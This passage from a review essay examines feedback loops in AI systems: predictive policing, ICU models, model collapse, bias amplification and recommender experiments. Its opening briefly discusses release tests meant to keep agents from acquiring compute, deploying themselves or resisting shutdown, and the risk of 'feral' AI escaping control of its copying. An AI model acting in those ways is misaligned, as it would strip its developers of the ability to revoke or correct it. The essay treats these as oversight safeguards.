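Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools and merged models that each version inherited. They would also set fixed conditions for release: the agent cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, its developers can revoke every variant, and it passes shutdown tests under distribution shift.

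Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules, which makes them easier to enforce than a general warning about evolution. But Rana and Singh do not say how to combine the five properties into an overall level of risk. Nearly every commercial chatbot faces selection pressure and inherits changes, so the two products differ mainly in the first and last rows. An assessment that looked mainly at these rows would give early warning of feral AI but could miss harmful traits that spread while people control all the copying.

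### A breeder who selects for engagement

Such traits are a problem for the argument from domestication even if no AI system ever goes feral. The breeders who produced the poisonous potatoes controlled their crops but did not know all the traits they were breeding into them. Domestication in the biologists' sense requires only control over copying, but breeders can't weed out bad traits, as Boudry and Friederich are confident they can, unless they also know what is being copied.

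Both sides accept that selection for engagement can cause harm. Müller and his co-authors warn that platforms may select for it even if developers select for docility. Drexler regards systems that please people in damaging ways as a more pressing danger than systems that fight for survival. Boudry compares selection for engagement to the design of addictive cigarettes, and says the harm comes from human intentions such as profit, not from blind evolution. This fits a company that knows what it is selecting for, but a company may also select a harmful trait unknowingly, because the trait is correlated with engagement.

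Suppose a company has many chatbot variants. Engagement and a harmful side effect both follow a bell curve across the variants, with a correlation of 0.3. The company keeps the 10% with the highest engagement and copies them exactly. Average engagement rises by 1.75 standard deviations, and the average side effect rises by 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53 standard deviations. The covariance term of the Price equation accounts for the rise in the side effect, which happens even though people make every decision about copying.

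The company can prevent the rise if it measures the side effect. If it ranks variants by engagement minus 0.3 times the side effect, with both in standard deviations, the average side effect stays the same and engagement still rises by 1.67, about 5% less than if it ranked by engagement alone. Even if random measurement errors vary as much as the side effect, the same rule keeps the average side effect the same, and engagement rises by 1.60. The rule fails if some variants seem harmless in tests but are harmful in use, because the company will then tend to keep those variants.

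Domestication therefore protects best against traits that breeders can detect and want to remove. It does little to prevent harm that nobody measures, or harm to outsiders that the breeder will accept. It also lets breeders respond once someone discovers a harm. Farmers can stop planting a poisonous potato, and a company can withdraw a harmful chatbot if it still controls every copy and is prepared to lose the engagement.

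## Do errors feed on themselves, and can operators tell?

Developers can fix only the faults they notice, and a feedback loop can make a fault hard to notice. When a system's mistakes enter its training data as facts, the next version scores better for repeating them. The convergence results for retraining don't rule this out, because retraining can converge on a wrong answer. Researchers have studied this problem in policing, intensive care and generated data, mostly by simulating the loop.

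### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Some records come from residents who call the police, but others exist only because an officer was there to see the incident. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when the software learns from incidents that officers discover.

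Their model is an urn with red balls for incidents recorded in area A and black balls for incidents recorded in area B. Each day a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the drawn colour. The drawn ball goes back either way, so an area's chance of a patrol equals its share of past records.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. An invented force starts with 10 records for each area and divides 200 patrols a month in proportion to the records. On average, the first three months look like this:

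| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | New records in A | New records in B | B's share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 11 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 97.6 | 102.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 96.0 | 104.0 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 52.6% |

B's correct share is 11/21, or 52.4%, but its share of the records passes that in the third month and keeps rising. Even if patrols were split in the correct ratio of 10 to 11, each patrol in B would find 1.1 times as many incidents, so new records would arrive in a ratio of 100 to 121. B's extra crime is counted twice, once in the number of patrols and again in what each patrol finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol.

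The proof concerns the limit, which may be a long way off. If the example continued in the same way, B would get about 60% of patrols after ten years and would take more than a century to reach two-thirds. Chance can distort the split more, and sooner. When both areas have the same crime rate, the final split in the urn is random, and its distribution depends only on the initial records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. With 10 of each, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so roughly one force in three would end up sending more than 61% of its patrols to one of two equally safe areas.

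Calls from residents are what Hardt calls a stable signal, because they arrive regardless of where the officers are. If the software gives calls and discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a final share of 53.6% in this example, which is only slightly too high. The result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in both areas.

To correct for discovered incidents, the software discards them in proportion to patrols. If 90 of 100 patrols go to A and both areas have a 10% crime rate, officers record nine incidents in A and one in B. The software then drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving an average of 0.9 in each. This wastes most of the data. The operator could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, as survey statisticians do with unequal samples. Neither method helps if nobody patrols an area, or if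 officers record a larger share of the crime they see in one area than in another.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with records from Oakland, California. They took past incident counts for pairs of areas and estimated current drug crime from public-health data. In the urn simulation of the two areas with the most incidents, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the simulation used only discovered incidents. They also simulated PredPol, commercial software that models crimes the way earthquakes and aftershocks are modeled. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates, even when the data included many calls from residents. With the correction, both simulations moved close to the correct split, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

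Ensign and colleagues used real Oakland records but simulated the patrols and the incidents those patrols discovered, as did the 2016 study by Lum and Isaac on which they built. Their work shows that the software's learning rule can create a runaway feedback loop. It does not measure how often police commanders follow such software closely enough for this to happen.

### False alarms in intensive care

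When doctors withdraw treatment because a model wrongly predicted death, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct, and the next version of the model learns from that death. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. About 10% of the patients in those records had died.

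Whenever their model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the researchers changed the outcome to death before the next update. They left missed deaths unchanged because they assumed those patients would die even with treatment. The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for 20% of survivors. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If doctors followed every prediction, the hospital would record 280 deaths, and almost two-thirds of them would be patients the model had wrongly flagged.

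AUC, the usual measure of accuracy for such models, can miss this damage. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example below, an update raises every score by 20 points, and the hospital flags anyone above 50.

| | Survivors' scores | Scores of patients who died | False positive rate | AUC |
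|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 15, 25, 35, 55 | 45, 65, 75 | 20% | 93% |
| After | 25, 35, 45, 55, 75 | 65, 85, 95 | 40% | 93% |

Twice as many survivors now get a false alarm, but the patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged. Something similar happened in the simulation with logistic regression, a simple linear method. After every update, the researchers reset the cutoff to bring the false positive rate in the accumulated data back to 20%, but those data now listed some earlier false alarms as deaths. On separate test patients labeled with their true outcomes, the false positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed flat. A hospital would find this harder to detect, because it never learns which patients would have lived if doctors had ignored the model.

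The problem sometimes shows up in AUC. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the updated model's AUC under feedback fell below that of a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without the feedback, updating had produced the better model. Feedback also changed which update method worked best. An earlier study had recommended refitting on the past year's data because this adapted fastest to an external shift, the hospital's change of record system in 2008. Under feedback, the same method was among the worst because it discarded the older records that the model had not influenced.

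Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case because real doctors overrule some predictions and some patients survive with less treatment. The false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time. No hospital could remove exactly the false labels, but leaving every flagged patient out of later updates worked almost as well. However, this also removes most of the genuine deaths that the model predicts correctly, and they caution that its success depends on the data.

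### Models trained on generated data

Model collapse is the decline of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

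Rare content can disappear through sampling alone. A phrase that appears in one in a million examples has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If a model learns only from that sample and reproduces it exactly, the phrase can't return in later generations. If each generation repeats this process, eventually only a single outcome remains. Limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in training add other errors.

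Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text generated by the previous version. Its predictions of real text got worse. By the ninth version, it continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

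In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier studies discarded the old data before training each new model, whereas data on the web accumulate. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. The middle column covers training sets that grow each round but contain only the latest model's output.

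| Round | New data replace old | Growing sets, all generated | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

When all data are kept, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. The error in the middle column grows without limit, so a larger training set is not enough to keep the error bounded if the original data are gone.

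Small language models trained on children's stories behaved as the theory predicts. Their error rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. The original "real" stories had also come from language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In models that generate faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

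A bounded error can still be a poor result. If all ten batches in the regression example had been real, the error would have fallen to about 0.1 instead of rising to 1.55. This counts as collapse if we expect more data to improve a model, but not if we only expect it not to ruin the model.

Hardt examines how quickly fresh real data correct an existing error, under the idealised assumption that every round has unlimited data. If each new training set is 10% real data and 90% output from the latest model, the distance from the true distribution shrinks by 10% per round. If developers instead add the same mixture to a pool that keeps everything, the distance falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1. Each halving of the distance then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the previous one. Keeping all data protects against new noise, but it also keeps old errors in the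 training data.

### When bias stays bounded

A feedback loop can also exaggerate a bias while the model's overall accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, so the most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses. If users post as many of these labelled pictures as there were originally, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that guesses "nurse" two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes but leaves the share unchanged.

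Their bound on the bias uses the number of new examples that people label in each round, m, the number that the model labels, k, and the bias that one round of training adds, δ. The total bias never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

The formula is easiest to follow at the point where the data's bias stops changing. If the data have bias B, the model has bias B + δ and labels a share k/(m + k) of the new data. People label the rest without adding bias. The data's bias stays constant when B = (B + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives B = δ × k/m. The model's bias is then B + δ = δ × (m + k)/m, as in the bound. If the model supplies 80% of new labels, the factor multiplying δ is 5. This equals 1/(1 − b) in Hardt's watch-time example with a feedback strength of b = 0.8.

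In an image task where half the pictures showed dogs, δ was small. The share of pictures labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 points over about 90 rounds with 80% model labels, while accuracy improved by 1.6%. Another task used activities, such as cooking, that the data already associated with women. About 70% of the people in these pictures were labelled female in the data, but the first model labelled 90% as female. With a δ of 20 points, the bound allows the share labelled female to reach 100%, and the share reached 97% within 16 rounds. Activities associated with men became more male in the same way.

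How a language model chooses its words also affects how much errors grow. Sampling picks words at random according to their predicted probabilities, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. The average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text in this experiment, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. Beam search also violated the bound, because it did not meet the bound's conditions. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which may have made the decline faster. Beam search can't be the whole explanation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues used sampling and their models still declined when new data replaced old.

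Several feedback loops can run at once. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated models that learned from generated faces and from labels assigned by earlier classifiers. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group vanished from the data.

### The collapse debate in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement comes from terminology. *Position* (2025) examined 28 publications on model collapse and found at least eight definitions, some of which conflict, so two results that seem opposed can both be correct. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the field, cites a proof by Dohmatob and co-authors that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved only that the error does not grow forever, so a model whose error levels off is consistent with both results.

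According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), models that learn from accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if standard assumptions hold and each round contains enough examples. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, although the counterexamples rely on models that change drastically when their parameters change slightly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), however, cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

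*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable, but it collapses if data from an unstable source reach it, even through other models. The debate has therefore moved from whether generated data are harmful to where they come from and what other data developers keep alongside them. Developers often can't tell where generated data on the web come from.

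### What a drift test measures

A drift test compares recent data with the training data. One common test, the population stability index, sorts cases into groups and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) across the groups. The table applies it to the ages of patients in the waiting room of an invented hospital that uses a triage system.

| Age | Training data | Recent data | Contribution |
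|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 25% | 0.0705 |
| 40 to 64 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 40% | 0.0705 |

The total is 0.141. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 is a major shift. The calculation uses only the two columns of percentages, so the index would be 0.141 whether the cause was an ageing population or the triage system. A more sophisticated formula couldn't distinguish the two causes either, because both can produce exactly the same data.

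Tests that monitor errors instead of inputs can fail for another reason, which Adam and colleagues point out: shift caused by a model tends to agree with the model's predictions, so the recorded error need not rise. They suggest looking for a suspicious improvement. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients die, and that before deployment their model flags 70 of them, along with 180 patients who survive. If those 180 false alarms also count as deaths after deployment, the model appears to have flagged 250 of 280 deaths, and the share it predicted rises from 70% to 89%. This jump is a good reason to investigate, but a new treatment policy introduced in the same month could also cause one. Hardt's method of estimating feedback strength from three successive models has a similar weakness when outside conditions drift.

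### Held-out groups and random exploration

To separate the two causes, an operator needs to know what would have happened without the system. The hospital could estimate this by handling a randomly chosen tenth of its patients under the old procedure. Both groups come from the same ageing population, but only the main group goes through the triage system. If patients over 65 made up 25% of the training data and now make up 30% of the held-out group and 40% of the main group, external shift accounts for 5 points of the increase and induced shift for the other 10. With 1,000 patients held out and 9,000 in the main group, the 10-point estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points.

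Holding patients out of the triage system can harm them. If the system spares one patient in 20 a harmful delay, holding out 1,000 patients causes 50 such delays. Halving the margin of error would require roughly four times as many held-out patients. The hospital must also continue the comparison long enough for slow effects to appear. To find out how the feedback loop affects the model itself, the hospital has to train a second model on data from the held-out group alone, because a model trained on everyone's data will carry the system's effects into both groups.

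Random exploration applies the same idea to single decisions. A police force could send a tenth of its patrols to areas chosen at random and estimate crime rates only from those patrols. In the earlier example, that would be 20 patrols a month. After about ten months, they would usually be enough to expose a runaway loop by refuting the belief that B has twice as much crime as A. A slight error would be impractical to detect, because distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% with the usual confidence would take about 15,000 random patrols, or more than 60 years.

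Some decisions are too serious to randomize. Adam and colleagues reject random exploration in clinics because doctors would stop trusting a model that gave different advice for two similar patients. The problem is milder for a lender, which explores by lending to some applicants it expects to default. Survey weights can reduce how much exploration is needed, but only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen.

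Both methods assume that the system does not affect the people it is supposed to leave alone. This assumption fails if younger patients hear that the hospital turns people like them away and stop coming, regardless of which group they would have been in. Suppose this spillover gives the held-out group 40% of the triage system's effect. The share of older patients in that group is then 34% instead of 30%, and the hospital measures an induced shift of 6 points when the true shift is 10. The hospital then wrongly attributes the other 4 points to ageing.

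Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If extra patrols push 20 burglaries from one district into a held-out district next door, the first has 20 fewer and the second 20 more, so the comparison shows a difference of 40 even though the total has not changed. Operators can reduce such errors by randomly assigning whole towns or hospitals instead of individuals, which also avoids giving doctors in the same ward inconsistent advice. But a trial with ten hospitals has only ten independent units to compare, however many patients they treat, so small effects are much harder to detect.

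Spillover is almost complete for generated text, because nobody can keep part of the public web free of it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect text collected before language models were widely used to become more valuable. That archive gives developers a clean sample of human writing, but it gets older every year. If the current web differs from it, the cause could be generated text or changes in how people write, and developers cannot tell which from the archive alone.

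## Do recommender systems change their users?

Platforms that recommend posts, videos or products can run randomised experiments on millions of people. They therefore offer better evidence about real feedback loops than policing or intensive care, where researchers have mostly simulated the loop. But people who say that recommenders change their users may mean any of three things:

- The feed changes what people see.
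- What people see changes what they want or believe.
- The system retrains on people's responses, which makes the change larger or longer-lasting.

A feed can show people twice as many angry posts without changing anyone's opinion. Like a newspaper, it can also change opinions without any model being retrained. Most studies test effects on what people see, fewer test effects on what they believe, and field evidence on retraining is rare.

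### What ranking changes in the feed

Twitter (now X) originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. When it began to rank posts with an algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

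An easier method is to compare a ranked and a chronological feed for the same person at the same moment, so that differences in taste between users can't explain the result. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Milli and co-authors collected such pairs from members of an online panel. Their audit showed that Twitter's ranking, which favours posts likely to attract engagement, promoted emotional posts and posts that disparage the other side. Comparing feeds in this way doesn't show whether ranking changes users' beliefs.

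In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts that participants would see in each kind of feed. In the ranked feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common.

Another audit, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also found less news in X's ranked timeline, but suggests that ranking may make the remaining news more politically moderate. A feed can contain fewer and more moderate news articles and still carry more posts from activists, so the two results are compatible. The 2024 audit also found that users' perceptions changed less than their feeds did.

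A platform that changes its ranking rules may change what users see less than it intends. Facebook has adjusted its feed several times to favour personal posts over publishers, and in 2021 it explicitly reduced the visibility of political news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared the political posts people saw after three such changes with a projection of what they would otherwise have seen. The volume of political posts changed by less than 1% over periods of up to four years. The study covers an unusually long period, but it relies on the projection because it had no control group.

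### Switching ranking off and on

The largest test of whether feeds change beliefs was a set of experiments that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with independent academics during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The experiment lasted three months, according to Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023).

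Users' feeds changed considerably. A summary of the study, IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reports that users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent much less time on the platforms. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Garcia (2023) notes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that many people have proposed reducing posts from like-minded sources. A related experiment on such posts, by Nyhan and co-authors, also found no effect on political attitudes.

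Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used ranked feeds, perhaps for years. Switching off ranking might not undo its effects if they are lasting. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited active US users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed.

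The table shows the effect of switching feeds compared with staying on the old one. Except in the last row, the unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants differ from one another. Affective polarisation means hostility towards the other party.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
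| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 more conservative | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No effect | No effect |
| Share following a conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 points, not significant |

For all attitudes together, the reported result implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off, which excludes a reversal as large as the 0.12 effect of switching on. Imprecise data alone therefore does not explain why switching off had no detectable effect.

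Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and the activists' posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. A chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had not. The effect can outlast the ranked feed without any retraining because users still follow those accounts.

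This explanation is plausible but not certain. According to PsyPost (2026), Widmer, one of the researchers, said the team had not expected such one-directional effects, so the experiment did not confirm an earlier prediction. Only some participants shared their account names, so the difference in who followed conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. The two columns also describe different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed actively, and those who did may react differently to new content. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't account for unrecorded traits.

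### Moving hostile posts

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension could move posts that expressed at least four of them.

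The study ran in summer 2024 and had 1,256 participants in two parallel experiments. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for one treatment group and added them for another. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. But both intervals nearly reach zero, and the follow-up survey took place a day after the experiment, so it is unknown how long the change lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the later survey.

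The two effects were similar in size, although exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by 23% in the other. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase. One possible reason is that the added posts agreed with the reader's politics, while the extension pushed down hostile posts of every kind. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

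Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in seven weeks, so X's ranking may not change how people feel about opponents on balance, although these results show that a feed can. Adding or removing hostile posts did not significantly change how much people used X or how much they shared or liked posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A system that learned from engagement might therefore promote political posts in general and increase hostility only as a side effect.

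### YouTube and users' own choices

Research on YouTube gives less reason for concern, but the findings are also mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that mostly show people what they already agree with. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) cites analyses of X and YouTube in which recommendations moved partisan users towards centrist content, as well as work that found ideological bias on YouTube. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Ribeiro and co-authors that documented rising exposure to extreme content along chains of recommendations.

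Users' own choices could explain much of what looks like the recommender's influence. Someone who watches extreme channels may have searched for them, subscribed to them or followed a link from another site. Suppose 30 of the last 100 videos a person watched on YouTube were strongly partisan, but only 20 of the next 100 are when an automated account with the same viewing history plays only what YouTube recommends. The person then watches more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied.

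The X experiment shows why this comparison can understate the recommender's effect. Participants chose to follow conservative activists, but after the ranking had shown them those activists. Researchers who began a study a month later would count the follows as the users' own preference. To find out where a preference came from, researchers need to observe people before the recommender has affected them, which is hardly possible on a platform that people have used for years.

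### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang studied a case in which users' responses seem to have changed the recommender itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes their field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so it worked with 28 celebrities, who recorded friendly clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and time to go to sleep.

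From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips. This made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and the bonus stopped once the user had received a clip. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most about one recommendation in 400.

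The researchers followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the control group. Reminder clips reached 18.5% of the first and 2.3% of the second. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect:

| Period | Late-night use compared with control | Total use compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | +3.6% to +6.9% | About +0.8% to +1.0% |
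| Weeks 7 and 8 | Still higher, +3.6% in week 8 | No detectable difference |

These figures are averages over everyone assigned to the boost, most of whom never saw a clip. If the whole increase came from users who saw one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93% during the campaign.

Luo, Yao and Zhang attribute the result to retraining. Before the campaign, the system underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and recommended it too rarely to get the data that would correct its estimate. The boost showed these users a clip that the normal ranking would have left out. Many responded well, so retraining raised the estimate, and the system kept recommending related content after the boost ended. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

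They tested this explanation in several ways. Users who never opened the app at night during the experiment showed no effect, which confirms that the boost reached only the intended people. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change either. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

The mix of recommended videos also changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most.

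The clips might also have created new demand for celebrity content by advertising it. To test this, the researchers measured how often users watched a video once the system had recommended it. If the clips had created demand, this rate should have risen most for content related to celebrities. It rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the system mainly corrected its estimate of users' existing tastes and matched videos to them better.

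Random assignment makes the increase in late-night use convincing, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The researchers expected the system to learn most about users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since it would already be confident about the others. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the groups differs significantly from the one that had received the most. Celebrity content gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games did. If gaming videos make up more of what people watch at 3 a.m., staying up later could also explain some of the change in the mix, even without retraining.

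The boost also gave each user only one clip. Anything the system learned about users in general would have improved the control group's recommendations too, so the measured difference must come mainly from what it learned about individuals. One clip is little evidence about a person, though it may have started a chain in which each video watched led to similar recommendations. The platform could have separated these effects by boosting the clips for a third group and excluding that group's responses from training. Any remaining increase in late-night use would have come from the users alone.

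The experiment does not establish that users' tastes already existed, because the researchers could observe only what people watched. A clip may reveal an existing interest in celebrities or help create one. Even a correct prediction of what someone will watch at 3 a.m. does not show that they want to be awake then. The study did not measure sleep or well-being.

If the explanation is right, retraining prolonged the effect but did not compound it. Weekly estimates of the increase in late-night use fell from 13.8% during the campaign to 3.6% eight weeks later, whereas in a runaway loop the increase would have grown. The decline looks more like Hardt's watch-time example with a feedback strength below 1, where a disturbance fades over rounds of retraining.

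### Individual and collective variety

Recommenders may also change how varied people's choices are. Individual variety is the range of things one person chooses, and collective variety is how evenly demand is spread over everything on offer. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose four customers each buy one product four times, and no two buy the same product. After the shop introduces recommendations, each of them buys coffee twice and tea twice. Each customer now buys two products instead of one, but the shop sells two products instead of four.

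Barlacchi and colleagues simulated this with real purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. Each simulation covered 24 months, and the recommender was retrained every month on the simulated users' choices. They compared eight kinds of recommender and varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that users took from recommendations. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few.

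In the Amazon data, more reliance on recommendations generally concentrated total demand. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. With the same recommender, coffee got 36% more purchases at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets got 86% fewer. Individual choices became slightly more even with most recommenders. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, attributed most of the gain in individual variety to medium and heavy buyers.

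In the Last.fm results, by contrast, individual listening became much more even at higher adoption rates, while collective concentration changed little. But part of the individual change came from people dividing their time more evenly among artists they already knew. The same kind of recommender can therefore have different effects in a shop and in a music service.

The 2026 study also found that individual choices became more concentrated from month to month at every simulated adoption rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the individual gain "illusory". This goes too far, because choices also became more concentrated at an adoption rate of zero, where recommendations can't have been the cause. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations still usually spread their choices more evenly than those who relied on them less.

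The measure itself may account for some of the decline. It uses a person's accumulated history and counts only items that the person has chosen at least once. If someone buys one favourite product and one new product every month, their Gini coefficient is 0.17 after two months and 0.46 after 24 months, although their habits have not changed. The coefficient rises because the total for the favourite keeps growing while every new product stays at one purchase.

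Experiments on real platforms have also produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations widened individual choice but concentrated overall demand, and others in which recommendations narrowed what people listened to. Ranking can also concentrate attention among the accounts a person already follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that users' retweets would be spread more evenly across those accounts than under ranking.

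### What a short test can miss

Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for one week, Gauthier and colleagues changed them for seven, and the 2020 experiment lasted three months. Slow changes are hard to detect over such periods. If a feed moved average opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the shift after seven weeks would be 0.07 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 in each group when they tested switching ranking on. If the shift continued at the same rate for a year, it would reach 0.52 standard deviations, and about 60 people per group would be enough.

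An experiment's result can depend on when it is run, even if the effect appears quickly. In the simulated chronological feed, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rose in about a third of the months. A platform that ran a one-month test could therefore wrongly conclude that chronological feeds increase engagement. Platforms may also change their algorithms during an experiment without telling outside researchers.

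Many tests compare fixed ranking rules, so they measure how people respond before the system has learned from those responses. In the earlier example of two equally good videos, the predictions were still equal after the first round of retraining, so a test that ended there would have missed the gap that appeared later. The systems in the political experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X may have continued to learn, but those experiments do not solve this problem because the researchers randomised only which feed people saw, and not whether the system could learn from their behaviour.

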